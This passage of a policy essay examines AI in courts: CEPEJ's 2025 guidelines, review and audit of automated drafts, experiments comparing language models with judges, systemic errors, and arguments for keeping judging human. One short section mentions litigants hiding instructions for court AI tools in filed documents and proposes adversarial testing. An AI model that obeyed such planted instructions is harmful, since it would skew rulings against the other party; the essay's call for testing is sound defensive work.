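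CEPEJ also asks judges to take a critical, "even dissenting" attitude to AI proposals. Training can help by teaching judges where a tool tends to fail, but it is hard to stay sceptical after a long day of reviewing correct drafts.

In a random audit, experienced people read the full files for a sample of approved judgments. This check does not depend on anyone's alertness during daily work. In Los Angeles, it revealed defects that routine approval had missed. CEPEJ asks for independent technical audits of AI tools, but auditing the tool alone would not show whether its users catch its mistakes.

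In the invented example, 1.2% of judgments still contain an error after review. An audit of 1,000 judgments would find about 12 with errors, so the court could conclude that the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 2.1%. If three people read each file for 14 minutes, the average time in the Los Angeles audit, the work would take about 700 hours, less than 3% of the time spent reviewing. A court could also insert a few drafts with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, provided it removes these drafts before they take effect. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags.

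Audits of approvals can threaten judicial independence if a ministry uses them to rank judges. The judiciary should therefore run the audits and publish error rates for the tool and the procedure without naming individuals. For the same reason, an average time per case works better as a basis for funding than as a rule for each judge. A ministry can fund an average of ten minutes and let judges decide which files need thirty. If the software's logs show that a court approves most drafts within twenty seconds, the court's president should ask whether the workload leaves judges time to read them.

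### A tool that is always on and a judge who may decline it

A judge's freedom to reject a draft also depends on whether she can refuse to receive one. Under paragraph 43 of CEPEJ's 2025 Guidelines, judges should not need to do anything to activate an AI system, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. CEPEJ gives certainty and consistency as its reasons. However, paragraph 57 gives judges the right to opt out of receiving AI suggestions, and paragraph 58 adds that the use of AI outputs must never be mandatory.

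Both positions have merit. If each judge chooses, a system may check the time limit for one borrower and not for her neighbour because a random draw sent their cases to different judges. If no judge can choose, the government that designs the tool puts its proposal in front of every judge in every case, which is the kind of pressure paragraph 57 is meant to prevent.

The paragraphs are easier to reconcile if running the system is separate from showing its results. The law could require the software to process every claim of a certain type and store the results, but let each judge decide whether and when to open them. A judge could then form her own view first. Parties could still correct the extracted data, whichever judge they had. This would partly achieve the consistency CEPEJ wants, though a judge who never opens the draft may miss an error that the software found.

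The solution works less well for tools that act before the judge sees the case. If software has already grouped the claims, indexed the file and filled in the template, the judge still won't have an untouched file if she declines its suggestions. Paragraph 58 covers all AI "outputs", and an extracted date is an output. A ministry that takes the right to opt out seriously would have to keep the original documents in a form the judge can use without the software's index.

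A right to decline automated drafts would also have to allow for the extra time it takes to work without them. If a court sets its targets on the assumption that every judge uses the drafts, a judge who declines them will fall behind her colleagues. Few judges will exercise the right on those terms, even if the statute guarantees it.

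## Reasons that depend on what machines can do

In paragraphs 24 and 25 of its 2025 Guidelines, CEPEJ tells judges to keep some tasks for themselves because it thinks generative AI does them badly. It wants people to assess evidence at trial because generative AI cannot develop a theory or work out causes. It leaves new questions of interpretation to judges because the technology has no "intrinsic understanding of what is true or false in reality". It also leaves them questions about recent legislation, which a model's training may not have covered.

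All these reasons could stop applying as machines improve. CEPEJ wants the Guidelines reviewed periodically as technology develops, and one of its footnotes suggests that a review may be needed soon. The footnote, which supports the claim about truth, cites a 2025 survey of methods for improving causal reasoning in language models, so researchers were already working on that weakness when CEPEJ adopted the text.

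CEPEJ's claim about understanding is hard to test as worded, because no court can measure whether a system understands truth. Courts can instead give the system and judges the same questions with known answers and compare how often each is wrong. A ministry needs the claim restated as this comparison, because a machine that errs in 5% of cases may be better or worse than the people who do the work now.

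### Invented citations

A language model may cite a judgment that does not exist. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, Norton and Rapoport (2025), a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, report that courts have punished dozens of lawyers for filing such citations. One database had recorded them in 120 court cases by May 2025. This figure counts only discovered cases and has no total to compare them with, so it is not an error rate. It also reveals little about tools connected to a court's own case-law database.

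The fault has become less common in tests. The law firm Linklaters put questions on English law to several models and scored the answers out of ten. According to Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, the best score rose from 4.4 in October 2023 to 6.4 in February 2025, mainly because the substance and citations improved. The firm still advised against using the models for legal advice without expert supervision. In August 2026 the US legal site Lawfare still described models that produce high-quality legal work alongside confident and consequential errors.

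Judges and machines both misread precedents, but machines more often cite cases that don't exist, which a judge working from a law library hardly ever does. This mistake is among the easiest to catch, because a short program can look up every citation in the official database and flag any that are missing. CEPEJ asks for this kind of automatic validation. It regards invented content as inevitable, or at best something developers can reduce, but a court only needs to keep it out of the judgment.

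Someone has to read the judgment to check that the draft describes the case correctly, because looking up the citation does not show this. The same would be true if a junior colleague had written the draft. Invented citations therefore justify requiring checks, but they are a poor reason to reserve drafting for humans permanently.

### Witnesses and causes

There is much less evidence on whether a machine could judge a witness. The experiments described below, which compare language models with judges, used only written case materials. Nobody testified, and no model had to decide whom to believe.

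People are not very good at detecting lies. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the participants were not judges, and a judge can also ask questions and compare the answers with the documents. But the result weakens the argument that a human must watch the witness's face. It should also make a ministry wary of software marketed as able to detect lies from faces, especially if the developer trained it on people's impressions of who was lying.

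CEPEJ lists systems that infer emotions among the practices the EU AI Act prohibits, and calls these prohibitions relevant to justice. But the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, so it would not stop a court from buying such a system. The court would have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk AI.

Norton's account of her own work suggests a better reason for hearings. She has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. If hearings change judges' minds because they bring out new information, the test for a system is whether it asks the right question. In the bank's claim for €6,000, for example, the system would have to ask the borrower what the bank told her on the telephone.

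A court can use case files to test CEPEJ's claim about causes. Suppose a borrower stopped paying because the bank had frozen her account by mistake. A tester could change only one date in the file, so that the freeze came after the missed payment and could no longer explain it. If the system still gives the freeze as the reason, it has probably followed the wording of the file instead of the order of events. Testing both the system and judges on a few hundred pairs of original and altered files would be more useful than a general statement about causal logic.

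### New questions and recent laws

A new legal question has no known answer, so testers cannot simply count mistakes, but they can ask experts which of two answers is better without revealing who wrote them. Salinas (2026) and co-authors at Stanford did this with questions from contract law courses. Professors wrote short answers, language models answered the same questions, and professors then chose blind which answer they would rather give a student. They also marked any answer that might harm a student's learning. University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) reports that 16 US professors took part in the study, which used 40 questions, and rated the AI answers above their colleagues'.

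The researchers chose questions that required weighing competing arguments, so the result counts against the idea that models can only repeat rules. But courts may have settled the underlying law long ago, which would have given the models plenty of text to learn from. The professors were also choosing an explanation for a student, and may have preferred clear writing. By contrast, a judge interpreting a contract term for the first time has to choose a rule that will bind people she has never met.

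A stricter test would use questions that a supreme court has recently answered for the first time. Testers would take a model trained before that judgment and give it only the papers the lower courts had. They could then compare its answer, and those of the lower-court judges, with the supreme court's. Some of those judges will have been wrong too, since a supreme court often takes such a case because lower courts disagree.

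CEPEJ's reason about recent legislation is the weakest of the three. A supplier can retrain the model or give it the text of the new law with each question. A court can test whether providing the text works by asking the model about the same statute with and without it. If the text is not enough because nobody has interpreted it yet, human judges have the same difficulty, and the question is one of new interpretation.

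### A war crimes appeal for judges and GPT-4o

The most direct comparisons with judges come from Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago. They gave language models the same cases that other researchers had used in experiments on sitting US federal judges.

The first case was an appeal in a war crimes trial. In the original experiment, described in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 judges 55 minutes each with one of four versions of the case. The versions differed in whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the case papers described the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. The briefs concentrated on one easily understood point of law.

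The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The size of the defendant's effect is very uncertain, because with only about 16 judges per defendant, the margin of error is around 30 points either way. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

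In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of law students and 31 of the judges who had taken part in the same experiment. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students showed the same pattern, and the judges showed the opposite. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students did so in 85% of theirs.

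Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote and the two researchers lightly edited, treats this as evidence that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. That goes too far, because a few failed prompts on one model cannot show where its behaviour comes from or whether training could change it.

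### A car accident for judges and GPT-5

Posner and Saran's second comparison, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary problem. Two people from the same US state have a car accident in another state, and the case comes before a court in a third. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given this problem to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each. The court was in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming's fixed rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's open standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, with the pair's shared home in the other state, and whether the claimant or the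 defendant was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the answer the researchers considered correct every time in all eight versions. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the model or the judges. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports the overall results, including those of other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
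|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |

The judge had to choose between two states' laws. The weakest models did no better than chance, and the two best made no mistakes. If a ministry had tested GPT-4.1 in the spring of 2025 and written a permanent ban based on the result, the ban would have been out of date by the autumn.

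Klerman and Spamann report that about 77% of judges followed the law under Wyoming's rule and fewer than half did under South Dakota's standard. If the two groups were equal in size, an average of 52% across both would mean that only about 27% followed the law under the standard. But Developpez's *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the second study's difference between the groups as not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with so large a gap. The two papers may count compliance differently.

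The design also makes it hard to tell why judges did worse under the standard. A judge who always applies the law of the place of the accident will be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota, without considering which doctrine applies. Many judges may have done something like this. According to a summary on the blog Conflict of Laws, judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard often used the older rule.

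### Whether strict rule-following is good judging

These results can be read as showing that the machine did the job better. Legislators and higher courts make rules so that people can predict how courts will treat them, and a defendant's charm should not affect an appeal. Parties also cannot argue against an influence that the judge's written reasons leave out.

In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad moral or social result. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks experienced judges are better than students must conclude that GPT-4o was worse than the judges. Posner made this point to an audience in April 2026 by asking whether they would want law students as judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's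 *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The argument about students is weaker than it looks, because experienced judges may be better than students at most things and still be worse at ignoring a sympathetic defendant. The precedent in the war crimes case was weak, so a judge who set it aside did not necessarily break any rule, and a model that followed it so consistently may have given it too much weight.

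The car accident case gives less support to the idea that judges depart from the law wisely. If they had departed from it out of fairness to the people involved, sympathy for one side should have made some difference, but the researchers detected none. The judges may have thought that one state's law produced a better result, relied on habit, or made mistakes. Posner said in his lecture that some made factual or legal errors.

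Human judges can also follow rules strictly, and many scholars criticise courts in Central and Eastern Europe for doing so. According to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), the usual complaints about this formalism are that courts rely on a narrow set of arguments from the statutory text, prefer the most specific rule to broader principles, and leave out considerations such as justice and efficiency. A formalist machine introduced by a ministry in that region might reproduce what judges there already do.

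Norton says she follows a binding rule even when she dislikes the result, but she may add a footnote saying so and urge the higher court to reconsider. The outcome stays predictable, and the higher court, which can change the rule, learns that it is causing trouble. A court could similarly have a system apply the rule and flag cases in which the result looks harsh. The experiments did not test whether a model would flag the right cases.

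The debt case contains both kinds of question. Few people would want judges to extend the two-year time limit for banks they like. But the law does not fix how much interest a careless lender should lose, so following it perfectly still leaves the amount to be decided. The accuracy scores in the table therefore provide evidence about the time limit but almost none about the interest.

### What one case cannot show

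Each experiment used one invented or adapted dispute with a single main legal issue. Running a model on it many times measures how consistently the model decides that dispute, not how often it would be right across a year's work. Real files have missing pages, unlabelled arguments and disputed facts, difficulties the researchers had already removed.

The answer key for the South Dakota version is open to argument. Legislators or courts adopt an open standard because they do not want to name the result in advance, yet the scoring counted only one result as correct. That may be reasonable for the most typical cases. In a less typical case, two careful judges could reach different answers without either being wrong, so a score of 100% would have no clear meaning.

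The comparison may also have favored the models. The judges spent less than an hour on an exercise with nothing at stake for any real person, and they might have done better with their usual time and assistants. The original experiments were published before OpenAI released GPT-5, so its training data could have included the researchers' discussion of the correct answer. A court that wants to know what a model can do should test it on unpublished case files.

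### Bias and hidden instructions

Bias is a reason for human judging only if people are less biased than machines. CEPEJ's 2018 Charter criticised biased risk scores in criminal cases, but people's decisions are uneven too. TLB's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law* describes research on car accident cases from 1963 to 2018. The researchers found some bias towards local residents in US state courts and some towards claimants in both state and federal courts.

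The latest field evidence on AI comes from the trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan. According to The Decoder, the researchers examined about 4,000 judgments and found no sign that the assistant had increased gender or religious bias in the judgments' language. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether outcomes were fair, because a judgment can use neutral language and still treat women worse.

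Bias is easier to test for in software than in a judge. A tester can submit the same file a thousand times, changing only the borrower's name or address, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would recognise the file the second time. Software has this advantage only if the court runs the test and the supplier allows it.

Manipulation is a different problem because an attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses. CEPEJ wants both procedural and criminal law to deal with parties who hide instructions for an AI tool in their documents. Such instructions do not affect human readers, but people have other weaknesses. In the war crimes experiment, a more sympathetic description changed judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's.

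Figures on how often hidden instructions succeed against court software would be more useful than either general point. Independent testers could collect these figures by trying to manipulate a tool before a court adopts it. They would need to repeat the tests regularly, because attackers will adapt to each new defence.

### One error in every case

A system that is more accurate than the average judge can still do more harm in one respect, because it may make the same mistake in every similar case, while different judges tend to make different mistakes.

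Suppose ten judges decide 1,000 debt claims and each gets 10% of their cases wrong. Their 100 errors are spread across all the lenders and borrowers. A single automated system deciding the same claims makes only 60 errors, but they all involve one lender, because the system misreads that lender's statements and treats late claims as if they were filed in time. All 60 borrowers wrongly lose, whereas the judges would have wrongly ruled against about six of them.

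Adding decision-makers helps only if their errors differ. If three judges hear each case and each errs independently in 10% of cases, the probability that at least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 28 cases in 1,000. Asking the same system three times doesn't help if it misreads a statement every time.

| | Wrong decisions with one decision | Wrong decisions with a majority of three |
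|---|---|---|
| Judges who err independently | 100 | 28 |
| One system that repeats its error | 60 | 60 |

Real judges are less independent than this. They attended the same universities and read the same commentaries, and the South Dakota results suggest that many can make the same mistake at once. The benefit of a panel is therefore smaller than the table shows, but it is unlikely to disappear.

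Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that a repeated error is easier to find and correct. If each of the 60 borrowers has a 5% chance of discovering the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The developer can then correct the fault, and the court can search its records for the other 59 cases. If each of the judges' 100 errors also had a 5% chance of being discovered, people would find only about five, and finding one would not help them find the others.

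The reply depends on somebody noticing the error, and borrowers without lawyers rarely do. If each has only a 0.5% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one of the 60 does is about 26%, and the fault could continue for years. The court must also know which version of the software handled each case, and the law must allow it to reopen final judgments. A ministry that relies on this argument should arrange all of this before the system starts work.

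Where the law leaves a choice open, there may be no error to find. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes research, coauthored by an employee of a legal software company, that tested whether five models would advise breaking a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Advising a party differs from judging, but the gap suggests that when a state chooses a supplier, it may also choose how its courts will use their discretion. Judges disagree too, and Posner and Saran consider the variety of their philosophies an advantage. Disagreements among judges produce appeals, which let a higher court hear both sides before it settles the point.

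### A review date and a test

A rule that keeps a task human because machines do it badly should state which failure it is meant to prevent. "AI may not decide whether a claim is in time until it makes fewer errors than court staff on real bank statements" gives courts something to measure, unlike "AI may not assess evidence". The rule should also set a date by which someone must review the measurements. Two years seems a reasonable maximum, given how far the scores moved between models released in the same year.

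The test needs a human baseline from the same files. Several judges should decide each file without seeing the other judges' answers or the system's. If two judges disagree on 15 files out of 100, any system will contradict at least one of them on each of those 15, and an agreement score has to allow for that. The testers should also count errors against borrowers separately from errors against lenders, because a low overall error rate can hide errors that always favour the same side.

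The size of the test sample also matters, for the same reason that Spain's samples could not prove an error rate of 0%. A perfect score on 300 random files is still consistent with almost 3,000 wrong results in 300,000 cases a year. Every new version needs its own test, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement.

Courts need a safe place to test models. Lawfare reports that US judges can avoid the most advanced models, try them through personal accounts on consumer terms, or use whatever their legal research services include. It proposes a closed testing environment under the courts' control. European judiciaries could share one, which would help smaller states that cannot afford their own. Each judiciary would still have to test the models on its own law and in its own language.

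A machine that passed the test would overcome only the objection based on performance. CEPEJ, for example, would reserve constitutional review for people even if machines became capable of it. A statute should therefore give its reasons for a rule separately, so that a good test result does not cancel a rule that also has another reason.

The statute must also say what happens if nobody has run the test by the review date. This could realistically happen, given the lack of systematic data that CEPEJ reported. Keeping the restriction until there are results is safer for litigants, but it would give people who want the task to stay human a reason to delay the test. The statute should therefore fund the test and name the body that must run it.

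## Reasons that would apply even to an accurate machine

Some arguments for human judges seem to be about principle but depend on how well machines perform. Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that decisions about people have an emotional and moral side, which algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. This objection would no longer apply if a system could handle it. We can find the reasons that would remain by assuming a system that decides as well as the best human judge and explains its decisions clearly, then asking what it would lack in three cases.

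- A driver receives a €35 parking fine and says the payment machine was broken.
- Two capable parents have separated. The mother wants to move 500 kilometres away with their seven-year-old daughter, and the law tells the court only to decide in the child's best interests.
- A court has convicted a man of his second burglary. The law allows anything from a suspended sentence to five years in prison.

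The phrase "as well as the best judge" has a clear meaning only in the driver's case, because the payment machine either worked or did not. In the cases of the girl and the burglar, it can only mean that well-informed people would consider the system's decisions at least as good as a judge's.

### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a test of whether a program is good enough to be a judge, named after John Henry, a folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and ten average judges decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts rates the written opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if the panel finds its opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's. Volokh would test fact-finding separately.

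Volokh reasons that courts exist to produce fair and sound decisions without too much cost or delay. A judge's oath, integrity and sense of responsibility are valuable because they help produce such decisions. If a program does so more reliably without them, litigants have lost nothing they needed. He answers the point about compassion in the same way. The burglar needs a compassionate judgment, and the panel can rate opinions for compassion as well as for logic. If it prefers the program's sentences, it should not matter that the program feels nothing.

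In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a democratic republic founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can ask the model for an opinion in advance. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a statute without adding their own views, have to welcome such a system.

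The weak point in Volokh's test is its reliance on persuasion. His program would write an argument for every possible result and choose the most persuasive. Experts would notice if an opinion about the parking machine ignored the maintenance log. But in the custody case, a skilled writer could make either result convincing, and a panel that reads only the final opinion would not see how good the argument for the other result was. A supplier who wanted to pass this test would design its model to be as persuasive as possible, which CEPEJ advises against.

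Volokh also suggests promoting an AI assistant to judge once human judges consistently adopt its drafts. Their adoption of the drafts is much weaker evidence than the blind panel, because people tend to defer to automated suggestions (automation bias).

Even so, Volokh fairly challenges defenders of a human core of judging to name something of value that the quality of the judgment does not already include.

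### Written reasons and real reasons

One argument for keeping decisions human is that a valid judgment must rest on reasons that justify it. The European Court of Human Rights' *La protection des droits de l’homme dans le monde de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) reports that the program CEPEJ criticised in its 2018 Charter predicted the court's decisions with about 79% accuracy. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues that even perfect accuracy would not turn such predictions into judgments, because a predictive system relies on correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts, and these justify nothing. Its output is therefore not a valid judgment, even when a good judge would have decided the same way.

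Volokh replies that the same is true of human judges, who often cannot say with confidence why they believed a witness and who also write their explanations afterwards. Courts can even test a program's real reasons the same way they test it for bias. If the burglar's sentence stays at eighteen months when his first conviction is deleted from the file, that conviction made no difference, even if the written reasons cite it.

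Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is therefore strongest against systems that reach a result in one way and justify it in another. It would not rule out a later system if testers could show that its stated reasons produced its decisions. The driver hardly needs this protection, because she can check the log herself. The parents and the burglar need it more, because appealing against reasons that did not affect the result wastes their time.

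### Self-government

Only one reservation in CEPEJ's 2025 Guidelines is expressly meant to outlast better technology. Paragraph 26 leaves it to people to decide whether a law complies with the constitution or with treaties. CEPEJ gives its reasons in three sentences, which leave some steps unstated. In full, the argument would be:

1. Whether a law is constitutional depends partly on values, and the answer changes with the spirit of the time.
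2. Citizens who govern themselves are entitled to settle such questions, either directly or through people who act for them.
3. An AI system is not a citizen and cannot take part in self-government.
4. People must therefore decide constitutional questions, however well a system could do it.

The best objection is that citizens could choose to delegate this task too. They already leave it to mostly unelected judges, who can strike down laws passed by an elected parliament. Volokh points out that politicians could give an AI test cases before appointing it, whereas human nominees usually refuse to say how they would decide. Politicians could also replace the AI every three years. Citizens might then know more about their highest court than they do now.

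People who delegate a power need to be able to take it back. Volokh concedes that reliance on AI judges might leave far fewer people who know the law. After thirty years without human constitutional judges, a parliament that wanted them back might struggle to find candidates. Paar (2026), a public law researcher at the University of Graz, argues that improving AI will never make it compatible with judicial decision-making, and that accommodating AI judges would require radically rethinking the judiciary's role in a democracy. If Paar is right, the choice to use AI judges belongs to whoever can amend the constitution, not to a ministry buying software.

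Volokh, one of the best-known defenders of AI judges, would accept an all-human council for the most controversial constitutional questions if citizens wanted one, and would leave the other 90% of the work to the AI court. He and CEPEJ therefore disagree less about constitutional review than about the rest of judging.

Few cases raise a constitutional question, but even a very minor case can. In September 2020, after a driver's challenge, France's Constitutional Council struck down a rule that made drivers pay a parking charge before they could contest it. An automated system for fines therefore needs a way to pass constitutional objections to a person.

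The argument also has some force in the other two cases. In Kieffaber's republic, legislators make the choices and the machine applies them, which works for a parking rule. But a law that refers only to "the child's best interests", or that sets a range of zero to five years, leaves part of the choice to whoever applies it. Parliament could reduce the problem by writing more detailed laws, though few family lawyers would expect a detailed custody code to suit most children.

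### Answerability

The Quebec courts' guidelines on generative AI give another reason. They describe the technology as "not subject to any form of accountability", according to CFJC Today. CEPEJ similarly makes judges alone responsible for their decisions. Neither text sets out the argument in full, but it seems to be this:

1. When the state takes someone's money, child or liberty, somebody must answer for the decision.
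2. Answering for a decision means explaining it and bearing some consequence if it was wrong.
3. Software can produce an explanation, but it has nothing to lose.
4. A person must therefore make the decision.

In practice, judges have little to lose either. European states generally protect them from lawsuits over honest mistakes, because a judge who feared being sued would not be independent. A judge who wrongly sends the burglar to prison for eighteen months will normally keep her post and salary. Somebody must answer for mistakes, but it doesn't follow that a human must decide the case. The minister who approved the system could answer for them, and the state could pay compensation.

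This objection succeeds for the parking fine. If the city refunds the €35 and an official apologises, the driver is roughly where she was before.

It is less convincing for the burglar. Suppose a minister approves a system that issues 50,000 sentences a year, 2% of them wrong. She can defend that error rate in parliament without considering whether this man is one of the 1,000 people wrongly sentenced, so nobody answers for his sentence. A judge who chose eighteen months has to explain to him, and perhaps to an appeal court, why twelve were not enough. The judge who lets the girl move away has to explain that decision too. Compensation also does much less good in these cases, because the state cannot give back months in prison or years of a childhood.

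The need for someone to answer for a decision is a reason to keep a human judge only if she makes the decision herself. If she only signs what the machine decided, the ministry can name her as the person responsible, but a convicted burglar still has nobody who can explain his sentence.

### Role reversibility and mercy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) focus more on whether a judge could ever be in the defendant's place than on what happens to her after a mistake. Their main example is the criminal jury.

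1. In a democracy, those who judge should be open to judgment under the same laws.
2. This makes judging a form of self-rule, because a juror who looks at the defendant knows that she could be sitting there.
3. No machine can stand trial, go to prison or lose a child.
4. Some judging should therefore stay human, even if machines become better at it.

They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

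Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes the best objection to requiring role reversibility. Role reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and AI judges might achieve those ends in another way, so it may be necessary only for human judges. For example, a judge who is subject to the law has a reason to apply it fairly, since she may need fair treatment herself. A system with no interests of its own would have no reason to favour one class of people over another.

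The reversal is also often theoretical. A judge without children cannot lose custody of one, and very few judges will face trial for burglary. The argument fits jurors and lay judges better than career judges, so a ministry that accepts it has a reason to involve more citizens in judging as well as to keep machines out of it. In France, by contrast, panels of five professional judges have since 2023 tried many crimes punishable by fifteen or twenty years in prison that used to go before a jury.

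A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), connects the idea with mercy. It claims that being open to judgment makes people more able to show mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. One way to defend the last claim is to say that mercy means choosing to punish someone less than they deserve. If a system shortens the sentence of every burglar who cares for a sick parent, a burglar who meets that condition is entitled to the reduction. The system is only applying a rule, though the people who wrote the rule may have been merciful.

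Volokh would answer that the burglar serves the same twelve months either way. Mercy is also hard to tell apart from favouritism. Some people would call the judges' apparent sympathy in the war crimes experiment mercy, but a less sympathetic defendant would call it bias.

Even if Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right about mercy, their argument doesn't show that a human must set the sentence. A system could set it and a judge could have the power to reduce it, much as many heads of state can pardon prisoners. Mercy has no clear place in the custody case, since leniency towards one parent is a loss for the other and perhaps for the girl. An official can cancel a parking fine out of kindness, but the stakes are low.

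### Being heard by a person

The Quebec guidelines also call judging "an intrinsically human function", based among other things on respect for dignity. The underlying argument is that the state owes everyone it judges serious attention to their account of events. That attention requires understanding, and a system that turns testimony into an output understands nothing. Sentencing the burglar by machine therefore treats him as an object to be processed, even if the sentence is correct.

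Aziz Huq, a US legal scholar, finds every justification for a right to a human decision inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. People's interest in taking part and in receiving reasons is not enough, because a machine can accept evidence and give reasons, and many human decisions involve little of either. For example, the official who rejects the driver's complaint may send her a standard letter. Huq also concludes that accuracy, the need for individual treatment, and effects on people outside the case do not support a general right.

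He would give people a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. For machines, he proposes a right to a well-calibrated decision: if a system assigns each person in a group a 20% risk of reoffending, about 20% of them should reoffend. This standard is useful for predictions about the burglar but does little for the parents, because if the girl moves, nobody will find out how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

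Existing law also allows a child to be heard by someone other than the judge. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives a child the right to be heard in proceedings that affect her, either directly or through a representative. A social worker could listen to the girl and a system could decide, giving what she said the right weight, as we assume here. She would lose only the experience of speaking to the person who has the power to decide. That is a real loss, but many children in custody cases already never speak to the judge.

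The argument is stronger for punishment. The philosopher Antony Duff argues that punishment should communicate blame to an offender as a member of the community he has wronged. A system can print words of blame, but blaming someone means holding him responsible, and the system holds nobody responsible for anything. Nor can it simply pass on the blame parliament expressed by making burglary a crime, because parliament has not judged the particular burglar. The length of his sentence should express how much blame he personally deserves, and it can do that only if a person has made that judgment.

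### The reserve of humanity

Spanish and Italian public lawyers have tried to turn reasons like these into a constitutional principle, which they call the "reserve of humanity". The name is modelled on the "reserve of law", the principle that only parliament may regulate certain matters.

Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, argues that discretion must be reserved for people. An authority that has a choice must weigh everyone's interests carefully, and he thinks this takes empathy, which machines lack. Software may apply rules that leave no choice. In his view, it can therefore issue the fixed €35 fine, but a person must make the custody decision and set the sentence.

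In Italy, the constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini argued in 2019 that decisions affecting people's rights should not rest on an algorithm alone. That December the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled similarly in a dispute over an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools. It required the involvement of a person who could check the result and reject it. Italy's 2025 AI law is stricter for courts. When they use AI, Article 15 reserves for the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the orders a court makes.

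Ponce Solé's version has two problems. If empathy matters because it leads to better decisions, it is no reason to reject a machine that is assumed to decide well already. Discretion also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. An official may have discretion to cancel a parking fine, while a judge has none when a life sentence is mandatory, yet hardly anyone would insist on a human for the fine and accept a machine for the life sentence.

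The comparison with the reserve of law is the most useful part of the idea because it shows who should decide which acts stay human. Parliament should decide this publicly, by statute, rather than leave it to officials to settle in a software contract. Italy has done this, but its rule treats an appeal against a parking fine the same as a prison sentence. It also covers only AI, so a ministry could argue that a program with fixed rules falls outside it.

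### What people lose while they wait

Every argument so far depends on a human judge being available. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, objects to that assumption in his 2019 book on online courts. He argues that people go to court to get a problem solved, and that judges and hearings are only one way of solving it. He cites backlogs of 100 million cases in Brazil and 30 million in India. Without a machine, many people there would wait years for a decision, which is also an injustice.

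Delay does the most damage in the custody case. If the court takes fourteen months, a seven-year-old has spent a sixth of her life waiting. By then she may have settled so firmly with one parent that the delay has decided the case. For this reason, the European Court of Human Rights requires courts to decide disputes about children especially quickly.

Human time spent on small cases also uses money that could pay for human time on more serious ones. France's parking tribunal issues 227,000 decisions a year. If each took a judge 20 minutes, they would use about 76,000 hours, enough for some 7,600 custody cases at ten hours each. Parking and custody judges are not interchangeable in France, but the same money could pay for either. Someone who wants judges to spend more time on custody cases therefore has a reason to accept less human attention to parking cases.

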